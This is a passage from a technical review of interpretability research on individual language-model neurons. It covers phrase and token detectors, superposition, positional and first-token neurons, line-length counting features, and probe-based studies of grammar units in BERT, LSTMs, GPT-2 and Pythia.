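A threshold of two is enough to pick out the right phrase. Nine neurons can encode only 12 such phrases, a modest gain, but the number grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. With 999 neurons, the layer can encode 166,167 phrases, and each neuron fires on 499 of them. Each neuron would seem highly polysemantic on its own, yet the layer as a whole would identify every phrase correctly.

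Gurnee and colleagues give several reasons why phrases are particularly easy to store like this:

- **There are a great many of them.** The number of possible two-token phrases is the square of the vocabulary size. Only a small share are worth recognising, but even that share could easily exceed the number of neurons.
- **Only one can occur at a time.** Exactly one two-token phrase ends at any given token. In the table, if "prime factors", "living room" and "side effects" could all be present at once, neurons 1, 2 and 3 would all fire and "social security" would be a false alarm. With phrases, this can't happen.
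- **A phrase is either present or absent.** If a property comes in degrees, a weak but real signal can look the same as interference from something else.
- **The evidence is clear-cut.** To detect "social security", a neuron needs only the current token and the previous one, which attention can supply. Recognising French may mean adding up many small clues, with no sharp line between yes and no.

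The second point depends on a distinction between two kinds of interference. If only phrase A is present, the model has to avoid detecting phrase B, which is fairly easy because B's neurons are only partly active and a function like GELU can cut off the low total. If both are present, the model has to distinguish "A and B" from a doubly strong A, which is much harder for GELU. Unrelated properties that each hold on one token in a thousand coincide on only one token in a million, and phrases of the same length never coincide.

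They also work through a geometric version, which packs $n$ mutually exclusive features into just two dimensions and recovers them with

$$x=\mathrm{ReLU}(WW^{\top}x+b).$$

Here $x$ has a 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others, and the rows of $W$ are $n$ points equally spaced around a circle of radius $\alpha$. With five features, the solution is $\alpha^2 = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$. The feature that is present gets 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours on the circle get 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the remaining two get negative values, which ReLU turns into 0. With ten features the points are closer together, so the solution requires larger weights ($\alpha^2 = 5.24$) and a more negative offset ($b = -4.24$).

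This gives a pattern to look for in real models. Gurnee and colleagues found large input weights combined with strongly negative offsets mainly in the early layers of all the Pythia models, where the phrase neurons are. They caution that other causes could produce the same pattern. They also note that the construction has as many neurons as features, so the overlap is in the two-dimensional vector that the neurons read, not among the neurons themselves.

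The claim that there are more features than neurons is another weak point. Gurnee and colleagues argue for it without counting features. Their argument is that GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and nearly every full name is a phrase of at least two tokens. A property can also be spread over several neurons without superposition, if the model represents it in directions unrelated to the neurons. To check this, they compared the 50 best neurons for each phrase with the 50 best directions from a random mixture of the layer's neurons. The neurons did better, which suggests that they are meaningful units here even though features share them.

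*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests compression on features learned from real text. It starts with a layer of 8,192 neurons, of which only a few can be active at a time. It then trains an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons, one eighth as many, to reproduce the first layer's outputs. The smaller layer came close, with a normalised squared error of 0.078 (zero would be a perfect copy).

The OPT and Pythia results conflict less than they first appear to. Voita and colleagues searched millions of neurons for any that met a strict rule, while Gurnee and colleagues chose phrases and looked for neurons that responded to them. A model can contain a few thousand clean token detectors among a much larger number of shared neurons. There are also far fewer tokens than phrases, so a model needs fewer neurons to reserve some for each token. But the models also differ in size, training data and activation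 function, and neither study separates the effects of these factors.

### Words, letters and previous tokens in GPT-2

GPT-2 also has neurons that detect single words. Gurnee and colleagues tested the GPT-2 neurons that recurred across separately trained copies and found that the most common type fires on a particular word or part of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers. This ranking covers only the small group of recurring neurons, where word neurons may be common because every copy of the model has to process the same frequent words.

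Some of these neurons are more specific than their label. A common word such as "on" can appear as four different tokens, with or without a capital and with or without a space in front. Gurnee and colleagues therefore checked whether each neuron responded to its token as a separate word, at the start of a longer word or in the middle of one. Neurons for the same word sometimes differed in which of these uses they responded to.

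These neurons are a little surprising, because a token's own vector already identifies it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the vector is too small to hold everything worth storing about a token, and that the neurons extend it. They also found many cases where several neurons detect the same word. Very few of these neurons had almost identical weights, so they are probably not copies. They might share a frequent trigger but differ in their rarer ones, or each might make different errors, which would partly cancel when their effects are added together.

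One group of word neurons responds to single letters. A letter neuron fires most strongly on a token that is just its letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. The recurring neurons include at least one letter neuron for 18 of the 26 letters.

Other neurons respond to the token before the current one. Gurnee and colleagues came across a neuron that fires when the previous token contains a comma, whatever the current token is. They reran their word tests with the labels shifted by one position and found many more, mostly in layers 4 to 6. An ordinary search for token detectors would miss these neurons because no single current token explains when they fire. The previous-token neurons also come later in the network than the word neurons, which is plausible because attention first has to copy the information from the previous position.

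### Do newer, gated models have them?

All the models in these studies have ungated neurons. For gated neurons, the number of detectors that meet the two-way 95% rule would depend on where researchers set the threshold for firing. The more recent evidence is less direct.

Some neurons in a newer model have labels that suggest they detect specific tokens. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one in layer 0 for tokens that correspond to "Answer" and one in layer 12 for "to" after certain words. A label is weaker evidence than meeting the 95% rule because it doesn't show how often the neuron fires on other inputs.

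Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B often respond to several groups of words. Their method looks for directions close to a neuron's weights that give extreme scores to a small set of tokens and scores near zero to the rest. It then blocks those tokens and searches again, 50 times per set of weights. To test a direction, they had a language model describe it and write 40 examples that matched the description and 40 that did not. Depending on the model and layer, the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 46% to 71% of the directions, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing one direction from the weights weakened the neuron's response to the matching inputs but largely preserved its response to others.

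So these neurons seem to combine separable triggers, much as the Pythia phrase neurons do. But the number of directions doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has, because the method always searches 50 times. Three of the four layers studied are also in the middle of the network or later, while the token detectors in OPT and GPT-2 are mostly in early layers.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide causal evidence on detokenization in a gated model, Llama-2-7B. They took words that the model normally reads as one token and split them by hand, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They measured success by how closely the model's later representation of the split word matched that of the whole word. Then they paired splits that worked well with splits that worked badly and copied parts of the computation from one to the other.

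When the two words differed in their first piece, copying the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap. When they differed in their second piece, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in twelve models from eight families.

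They also argue that the layer does not work as a discrete lookup, in which a stored pattern either matches or doesn't. When they scaled the layer's output up from zero to its normal strength, the match with the whole word improved smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence about individual neurons, because they scaled the summed output after the neurons had already fired. The effect could be smooth even if every neuron responded in an all-or-nothing way.

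The suppression result may carry over least well to gated models. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in their 12 gated models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tended to add more of what they detected, while neurons that subtract it appeared mostly in later layers. In GPT-2, the subtracting neurons are mostly in early layers, as are OPT's token detectors. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are quite different inside. But their comparison describes most of the neurons in each layer, and token detectors made up only about 0.2% of the largest OPT model. A similarly small group of neurons in a gated model's early layers could subtract the tokens that trigger them without visibly changing the overall pattern.

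## Do some neurons respond to position rather than to content?

While looking for dead neurons in OPT, Voita and colleagues noticed neurons that fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was about. They then searched for positional neurons, whose firing depends on a token's position more than on the token itself.

OPT makes such neurons easy to form. It has a learned vector for each position and adds it to the token's own vector at the input. If we ignore attention and normalisation, a neuron in the first layer receives

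$$w_{\text{in}}\cdot e + w_{\text{in}}\cdot p + b,$$

where $e$ is the token's vector and $p$ the position's. When the second term varies much more than the first, the neuron's firing depends almost entirely on position.

### The mutual information test

Voita and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and public code. For each neuron, they computed the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much a token's position tells us about whether the neuron fires. Let $f_t$ be the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $t$, and $f$ its activation frequency over all $T$ positions. The score is

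$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t\ln\frac{f_t}{f}+(1-f_t)\ln\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right].$$

It is zero if the neuron fires equally often at every position. Voita and colleagues selected the neurons that scored above 0.05.

Suppose a neuron always fires in one half of the positions and never in the other. Its overall frequency is 0.5, and every position contributes ln(1/0.5), so it gets the highest possible score, 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

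Now suppose a neuron fires 60% of the time in one half and 40% of the time in the other. Every position contributes 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), which is 0.109 − 0.089, or 0.02. This neuron falls below the cut-off. To pass, it would need frequencies of about 66% and 34%. (Voita and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithm. Base 2 would multiply the scores by 1.44, and the first neuron would still pass and the second still fail.)

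The score also depends on how many positions the neuron covers. A neuron that always fires on the first five tokens and never afterwards depends entirely on position, but it scores only 0.017, because "it doesn't fire" is a safe guess for almost every token. To pass, such a neuron would have to cover at least 18 of the 2,048 positions. So the test is bad at finding this kind of neuron, which is the kind that prompted the search.

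A high score could also come from content, because position and content are related in real text. For example, code files often begin with a licence notice, so a neuron that detects licence notices would fire mostly near the start of code files and could look positional. But it would not show the same pattern on Wikipedia articles or mathematics problems. The clearest positional neurons had the same firing pattern in all three sources.

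This comparison can't rule out that a neuron responds to a property of the content that changes with position in every kind of text. For example, later tokens are more likely to repeat an earlier one, so a neuron that detects repeats would fire more often towards the end of any text. But its firing rate would rise gradually, whereas the clearest positional neurons switch between never firing and always firing.

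### Four firing patterns

Voita and colleagues sorted the selected neurons by how their activation frequency changes with position:

| Pattern | Activation frequency across positions |
|---|---|
| Oscillating | Alternates between high and low over several ranges |
| Both extremes | Near 1 in some range and near 0 in another, usually with a single switch |
| One extreme | Near 1 or near 0 in some range, but never both |
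| Other | Changes a lot with position but never settles near 0 or 1 |

Each pattern has a strong and a weak form. For the first three, the frequency in the relevant ranges is exactly 0 or 1 in the strong form and only close to it in the weak form. The strong form of the last pattern is smoother than the weak form, meaning that the frequency at one position is a good guide to the frequency at the next.

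The second layer of the 125M model has ten strong oscillating neurons. Their ranges are similar but shifted relative to one another, so that together they cover all positions and none is redundant.

An oscillating neuron can't identify a position alone, because it fires in several separate ranges. But a few positional neurons can do it together. As an invented example, divide the 2,048 positions into eight stretches of 256 and take three neurons, where 1 means that the neuron fires:

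| Stretch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B oscillate with the same pattern, shifted by one stretch, while C switches once. Every stretch has a different combination, so three neurons distinguish eight stretches.

The smaller OPT models have both kinds of neuron, and Voita and colleagues infer from the firing patterns that these models can derive a token's absolute position fairly accurately. They did not ablate the neurons, so we don't know how much the later layers depend on them.

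### Effects of scale, training length and position encodings

Oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the neurons that reach both extremes also disappear, and those that reach only one become more common.

Voita and colleagues interpret this as evidence that stronger models rely less on absolute position. They may be right, but the test examines neurons one at a time, so it could miss position information that a large model spreads over many neurons.

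Training length also matters. Voita and colleagues trained their own 125M models on a smaller dataset of 3 billion tokens and compared them after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. All three had very strong positional patterns, but only the one trained longest had oscillating neurons. If the larger OPT models trained for fewer batches than the smaller ones, that may be why they lack oscillating neurons, rather than their size.

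They also trained a 125M model without any position encodings, for 300,000 batches. It still had many strong positional neurons, but no oscillating ones. It relied on simpler patterns, such as neurons that fire only before or only after a certain position.

A model can get position information without positional encodings because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly, the first token gets a tenth of the weight at position 10 and a thousandth at position 1,000. A neuron can switch on or off once, when this share falls below a threshold. To oscillate, it would need a signal that repeatedly rises and falls, but this share only shrinks. This may be why the model had no oscillating neurons, although Voita and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

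The number of positional neurons rises and falls once in roughly the first third of the network and again in the rest, where the positional patterns are weaker. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model first uses position to detect local patterns such as short phrases, then to process longer contexts, but they did not test this either. OPT-350M has no dead neurons and few signs of token detectors, but it does have positional neurons, so whatever removes the first two kinds doesn't remove the third.

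### Why they don't fit the key-value view

A strong positional neuron fires at certain positions regardless of the text, and Voita and colleagues found that its output weights don't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens. It therefore doesn't fit the key-value view, in which a neuron responds to a pattern in the text and helps predict the next token.

The key-value formula still holds for these neurons, but its usual interpretation doesn't fit them. They more plausibly supply position information to later layers, though showing this would require finding the parts of the model that use it.

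### The replication in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied the mutual information test to GPT-2 and found positional neurons with a similar variety of patterns, mostly in layers 0 to 2. The neurons they show recur across separately trained copies of the model, so they are not due to chance in a single training run. GPT-2 uses GELU, so positional neurons don't require the ReLU activation that OPT uses.

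It is not obvious why these neurons exist. Like OPT, GPT-2 has a learned vector for every position, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that training could have put the same information directly into those vectors. The vectors may be too small, the explanation they suggest for word neurons, but they do not test this.

### Neurons for the start of a text

Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that fire at the first position, on the token that marks the beginning of a text. One neuron with larger output weights could add the same vector, so having this many seems wasteful. One explanation they consider is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights during training. Doubling one neuron's output weights quadruples their penalty, while using two neurons to produce the same effect only doubles it.

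The start of the text matters because attention heads with nothing relevant to attend to often attend to the first token. Each head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. In GPT2-medium, the median head's output from the first token is 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to the first token has little output.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced how the first token comes to play this role in Llama 2. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output from the first attention layer differs from that of later tokens. One neuron in layer 0 perfectly separates first tokens from the rest. A few neurons in a later layer then add very large values to the first token's vector, which became much smaller when the researchers set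 those neurons to zero. Attention layers after that give the first token a lot of weight. The researchers found similar mechanisms in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

When a text always starts with the same special token, a neuron that fires there could be responding to the token or to its position. Putting other tokens first can separate the two. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary trigger the very large values in the residual stream when they come first, as do 127,956 of 128,256 in Llama 3 8B. The effect therefore hardly depends on which token comes first, though these counts don't measure single neurons.

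However, Yona and colleagues found that the neurons in Llama 2 also fire on long runs of a single repeated token, so "first token" is not quite the right label for them. Attention averages vectors from the current token and those before it, and the average of many identical vectors is the same as one of them. After enough repetitions, the earlier text has little weight in the average, and the attention output looks like that of a first token. The neurons therefore seem to respond to a token preceded by almost nothing different from itself, which in ordinary text is nearly always the first one.

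### Are there positional neurons in rotary models?

OPT and GPT-2 use learned absolute positions, but most current models use rotary encodings. These rotate attention's query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, so the comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Models with rotary encodings don't add a position vector to the residual stream, so their feed-forward neurons can get position information only from the output of attention layers.

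This also makes position harder to isolate, because a rotary model has no position vector to separate out. GPT-2 Small has one, and Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximated its first-layer attention by treating position and token identity as separate terms. The approximation typically moved only about 5% of the attention weight to different tokens.

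Few studies have tested rotary models for positional neurons. The start-of-text neurons in Llama and Mistral are the clearest examples, but they distinguish only the first position from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues included Pythia-160M, a rotary model, in their study of recurring neurons but reported no results for positional neurons in it. Other studies of rotary models have looked for position in the residual stream.

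Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, averaged each coordinate of the residual stream over 2,000 random strings in models including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. They found some coordinates that rose or fell steadily with position. Their experiments suggest that this trend comes mainly from the rule that tokens attend only to earlier tokens, rather than from the rotary encoding.

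The averaging removes the effect of content, so it doesn't show how much content matters. A coordinate could vary widely with the text, drift only slightly with position, and still have a steady average. It would score poorly on a test like mutual information, which measures how much knowing the position helps predict the activation. But the position information in these coordinates can affect the model. When Yu and colleagues subtracted a fixed value from one coordinate in Mistral-7B for a single entry in a list, the model attended to that entry much more.

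In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. In Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary position embeddings, they found features that track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. The paragraph and sentence features were prominent before layer 10, while the text features appeared throughout the network. Line breaks added only for formatting did not reset the paragraph features, so these features seem to follow real paragraph boundaries.

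Sun and colleagues compare the start-of-text features to positional neurons, but a feature is a direction in the residual stream and may not match any single neuron. Their test would also miss oscillating patterns because it used rank correlation, which is strong when a signal mostly rises or mostly falls with distance but close to zero when it goes up and down many times. We therefore can't conclude that Gemma lacks oscillating patterns.

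### Position within a line

In text with a fixed line width, the important position is the number of characters since the last line break. Older recurrent networks had neurons that tracked line length, a finding Voita and colleagues credit to Karpathy and colleagues (2015). A transformer has to combine several pieces of information to track this number, because its input doesn't include the length of each token.

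*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding " tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but " aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break if "aluminum" is the likely next word. The prediction therefore requires the current character count, the line width and the length of the likely next word.

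The researchers used a method related to sparse autoencoders and found ten features for the character count. Each fires over a limited range, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another, and the ranges are wider for higher counts. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strength gives a more precise estimate than either could alone. The features divide up character counts in a similar way to how OPT's ten oscillating neurons divide up the positions in a text, although they are learned features rather than neurons.

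The features also trace a curve. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Nearby counts have similar vectors along this curve.

A curve has an advantage over a straight line when the model compares the count with the line width. Attention compares vectors with a dot product. If both quantities were single numbers, their product would just keep growing as the count increased. But if they are points on a circle at angles $\theta_c$ and $\theta_w$, the dot product is proportional to

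$$\cos(\theta_c-\theta_w),$$

which is highest when the two match. Rotating one of them first moves the peak, so that it comes shortly before the line is full. In Haiku, certain attention heads do something similar with the more complicated curves. Several heads have different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of how many characters remain.

Interventions show that the model uses this representation. Removing the six-dimensional space from an early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

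Attention heads do most of this counting. Their outputs affected the character count four times as much as the feed-forward layers did. Five heads in the first layer were enough to predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97. The heads roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. The researchers left the feed-forward layers out of this part of the analysis, so we don't know whether any single neuron in Haiku tracks position within a line.

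*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe on layer 5 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.86. Removing the curve's three main directions sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring its representation of character counts closer to an ideal spiral, without training it directly on line breaks. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved spiral into the original model, the error fell just to 12.9. So the spiral matters for placing line breaks, but most of the improvement must have come from other changes in the activations.

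A related mechanism works for other kinds of length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. They found three attention heads in layer 18 that compare the current position with the target length. One has its largest output early in the sentence, one around the middle and one near the end, and their combined output peaks just before the target. The same heads are active when the model has to infer the length from earlier examples, such as DNA sequences of equal length. As in Haiku, the positions and target lengths lie on matching curves, and Dunefsky and colleagues identified attention heads rather than feed-forward neurons.

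## Do some neurons detect grammar?

A word's spelling usually indicates its part of speech, but "run" can be a noun or a verb. Spelling can also leave number unclear, since "make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make". A neuron that detects grammar should respond differently to these different uses, which a neuron that just fires on a list of verbs won't do. Researchers were looking for grammar neurons before transformers became standard, but much of the early work uses "neuron" for any single number in a model's hidden state. "Dimension" is a better word for these numbers, since most of them don't come from a feed-forward layer.

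### Ranking dimensions with a probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied recurrent networks trained for translation and for language modelling. The translation model represents each input word with 2,000 values. They trained a linear probe on all of these values to predict the word's part of speech, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i\mid x_i)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

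where $l_i$ is the correct tag for word $x_i$ and $\theta$ holds the probe's weights. The first penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful dimensions to zero. The second spreads weight over dimensions that carry the same information, so that the probe doesn't keep one of them and discard the rest. They then ranked the dimensions by the absolute size of their weights.

To test the ranking, they kept only the top 10% of dimensions and set the others to zero. The probe's accuracy on English fell from 93.5% to 69.8%, compared with 15.8% when they kept only the bottom 10%. When they retrained the probe on each set, it reached 89.1% with the top 10% and 80.6% with the bottom 10%. So the ranking finds the dimensions the original probe relied on, but much of the same information is also available in other dimensions.

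Most of that information may be about the word itself rather than its grammar in context. Giving every word its most common tag was 91.6% accurate, only about two points below the probe.

Some single dimensions still had a recognisable pattern. One was strongly positive on the third-person verb "supports" and strongly negative on "misappropriated". Another responded to German articles. A third looked like a negation detector. Its top ten words included "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", but also "whether" and "appeal".

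Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to four models, including BERT, a transformer with 9,984 dimensions across its layers. They used four sets of labels: parts of speech, word meanings, phrase boundaries, and "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the words around it. The table gives BERT's accuracy (in percent) when the probe kept all dimensions or only a fifth of them:

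| Labels | All | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Word meaning | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Phrase boundaries | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| Supertags | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 |

The choice of dimensions matters a lot for parts of speech, but for supertags, which need the most syntax, the top dimensions barely beat random ones. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about complex properties is spread widely and redundantly. In ELMo, a recurrent model, however, the top dimensions beat random ones by 27 points on supertags.

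After retraining, a probe needed 400 of BERT's dimensions to come within half a point of the accuracy it reached with all of them on parts of speech, and 1,500 on supertags. The 400-dimension probe also memorised less. When each word had a random tag instead of its real one, it got about 64% right, compared with about 82% for the probe on all dimensions.

Interjections and the word "to" needed fewer dimensions than plural proper nouns. Durrani and colleagues explain that such words can be recognised with little context. This also makes them weak evidence for grammar detection, because a dimension that only identified the word would work just as well.

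In most of the models, the top dimensions for parts of speech were mainly in the lower layers and those for supertags in the higher ones. In BERT, both kinds were spread across all the layers.

### Number units in a recurrent model

A probe can show that a model contains information about grammar, but not that the model uses it. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, directly tested whether a model uses such information. They studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 1,300 units in two layers. After "the boy near the cars", the model should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", even though the nearest noun is plural. The researchers set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the model still gave the correct verb form the higher probability.

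Of the two units that stood out, one mattered only when the subject was plural and the other only when it was singular. A dash in the table means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Full model | Without plural unit | Without singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
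| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |

In the sentences where the two nouns differ in number, removing one unit out of 1,300 left the model's accuracy close to the 50% that guessing would give.

The simplest sentences were unaffected because other units also carry number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten units that encode the number of the most recent noun, whatever its role. These units give the right number for "the boy greets" but switch to plural at "cars" in the harder sentence. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the simplest sentences more than removing random sets of the same size.

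How do the two long-range units keep the subject's number while another noun goes by? An LSTM unit updates its memory $C$ at each word by

$$C_t=f_t\,C_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde C_t,$$

where $\tilde C_t$ is the new information and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. If $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the unit keeps its old value and ignores the current word. The singular unit stores a value at "boy", then its gates stay close to this setting until the verb.

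The gates need a signal for when to do this. To find units that track sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict the number of open phrases at each word. For example, in "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count climbs to six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". They chose examples in which the count did not simply grow with word position.

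One of the units with the highest weights stays active from the subject to the main verb, even when another verb comes in between, and its activity drops right afterwards. Its connections to both number units push $f_t$ towards 1 and $i_t$ towards 0, the values required to retain the subject's number. The connection weights and the timing are the evidence that this unit controls the other two. Lakretz and colleagues also removed the structure-tracking units as a group, which reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun.

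This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, and the key findings held in models retrained from other starting points. The result may not carry over to transformers, where attention can retrieve information directly from the subject, so no single neuron has to store it. In a newer transformer, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces subject-verb agreement to a circuit of about 100 feed-forward neurons.

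### How many dimensions does a property need, and do languages share them?

The weights of a probe can be a misleading guide to which dimensions matter when the dimensions are correlated. An alternative is to measure how well each set of dimensions predicts the property but, as in sparse probing, there are too many sets to test them all. Even a search that adds one dimension at a time would have to train more than 37,000 probes to pick 50 of multilingual BERT's 768 final-layer dimensions.

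Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided this with a probe that needs training only once. For each value $v$ of a property, such as "past" for tense, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of words with that value. The probability of $v$ given only the dimensions in a set $C$ is then

$$p(v\mid h_C)\;\propto\;p(v)\;\mathcal N(h_C\mid\mu_{v,C},\,\Sigma_{v,C}).$$

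Leaving out a dimension means deleting its entry from the mean $\mu_v$ and its row and column from the covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. This requires no retraining, so the search can try thousands of sets of dimensions with little compute.

They applied this to 36 languages. On average, about 35 of BERT's dimensions captured most of what the probe could find about a grammatical property. In English, two dimensions largely separated present from past tense. FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, needed only about 10 dimensions. Its best two removed 31% of the uncertainty about a property on average, roughly twice as much as BERT's best two.

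They preferred this measure to accuracy. Their probe for Latin was slightly over 65% accurate, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well. The dimensions removed almost none of the uncertainty.

The figure of 35 depends on the probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that the real vectors are unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution, and their estimates of the information sometimes fell as they added dimensions, though the true value can't. The results are therefore a minimum for the information a set of dimensions contains. A better probe might find more information or need fewer dimensions.

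*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) tested whether the few dimensions that carry a property in one language, such as the gender of nouns or the mood of verbs, also carry it in others. It used a probe from *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), which also avoids testing every combination of dimensions. It selected the relevant dimensions separately for each of 43 languages in two multilingual models, m-BERT and XLM-R, then measured the overlap between languages.

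In *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Stańczak summarises the results as showing that the models share dimensions across languages. The overlap tends to be larger for closely related languages and for languages with a lot of training data. Two random sets of 50 dimensions out of 768 would have about three in common, so only a larger overlap is informative.

The effect of relatedness could come from similar grammar or from the many words and word fragments that related languages share. Earlier researchers had proposed this shared vocabulary as the reason multilingual models generalise between languages. A stricter test would compare languages with similar grammar but different scripts, where shared fragments can't contribute much.

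### Grammar neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia

Feed-forward neurons can respond to grammar too. Among the GPT-2 neurons that recur across separately trained copies, Gurnee and colleagues found many that fire selectively on basic grammatical properties, such as negation, plurals and verb forms. They used labels from spaCy, a language-processing library, for each word's part of speech, form and role in the sentence.

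These neurons are spread across the network, unlike GPT-2's word and positional neurons, which are mostly in the first few layers. This is closer to the spread that Durrani and colleagues found in BERT than to the division into lower and higher layers in their other models. The comparison is loose because a recurring neuron is not the same as a dimension with a large probe weight.

Some of the GPT-2 neurons may detect words rather than grammar. English expresses negation with a handful of words, so a neuron that fires on "not", "no" and "never" would match a negation label well without using context. SpaCy's tags are also predictions, so when a neuron's activation doesn't match the tag on an ambiguous word, the tag may be wrong.

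The Pythia study tested more grammatical properties than any other kind: 16 parts of speech, 29 sentence roles and 22 properties of word form, such as tense and number. Gurnee and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer neurons for each property. Larger models did need fewer for programming languages and facts about people, but the number needed for parts of speech changed little with model size.

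Their explanation is that models learn properties in order of usefulness. Parts of speech help with almost every prediction, so even the smallest model learns them, while only larger models have neurons dedicated to rarer properties. Size can also have the opposite effect, because a large model has room to split a broad property among several narrower neurons, and then no single neuron matches the broad label well.

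### A passive neuron and a verb neuron that skips passives

Two neurons in Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the Pythia study, show how a neuron's category can differ from a grammatical label. Gurnee and colleagues found the first, in layer 8, when they probed for passive verbs. It fires on all the passive verbs, such as "written" in "the letter was written by Anna", so its recall was high. But it had low precision because it also fires on adjacent prepositions, such as "by", and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, such as "written" in "the letter written by Anna".

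The second neuron, in layer 9, came from the probe for verbs and had high precision but low recall. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives such as "write" in "to write a letter". But it doesn't fire on passive verbs, verbs that modify a noun as an adjective would, plural main verbs, or past participles in some other roles.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't assume a model's categories will be familiar or convenient to humans. The second neuron is the better example of this because its category is "verb" with a list of exceptions, and no standard grammatical term covers the remaining verbs.

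The first neuron matches a familiar grammatical category better than its low precision suggests. Many grammarians would also call "written" passive in "the letter written by Anna", so some of the false alarms may come from a narrow label. The other false alarms are also close to passives, which suggests that the neuron detects one broader category rather than being polysemantic. "Part of a passive construction" might be a better label than "passive verb".

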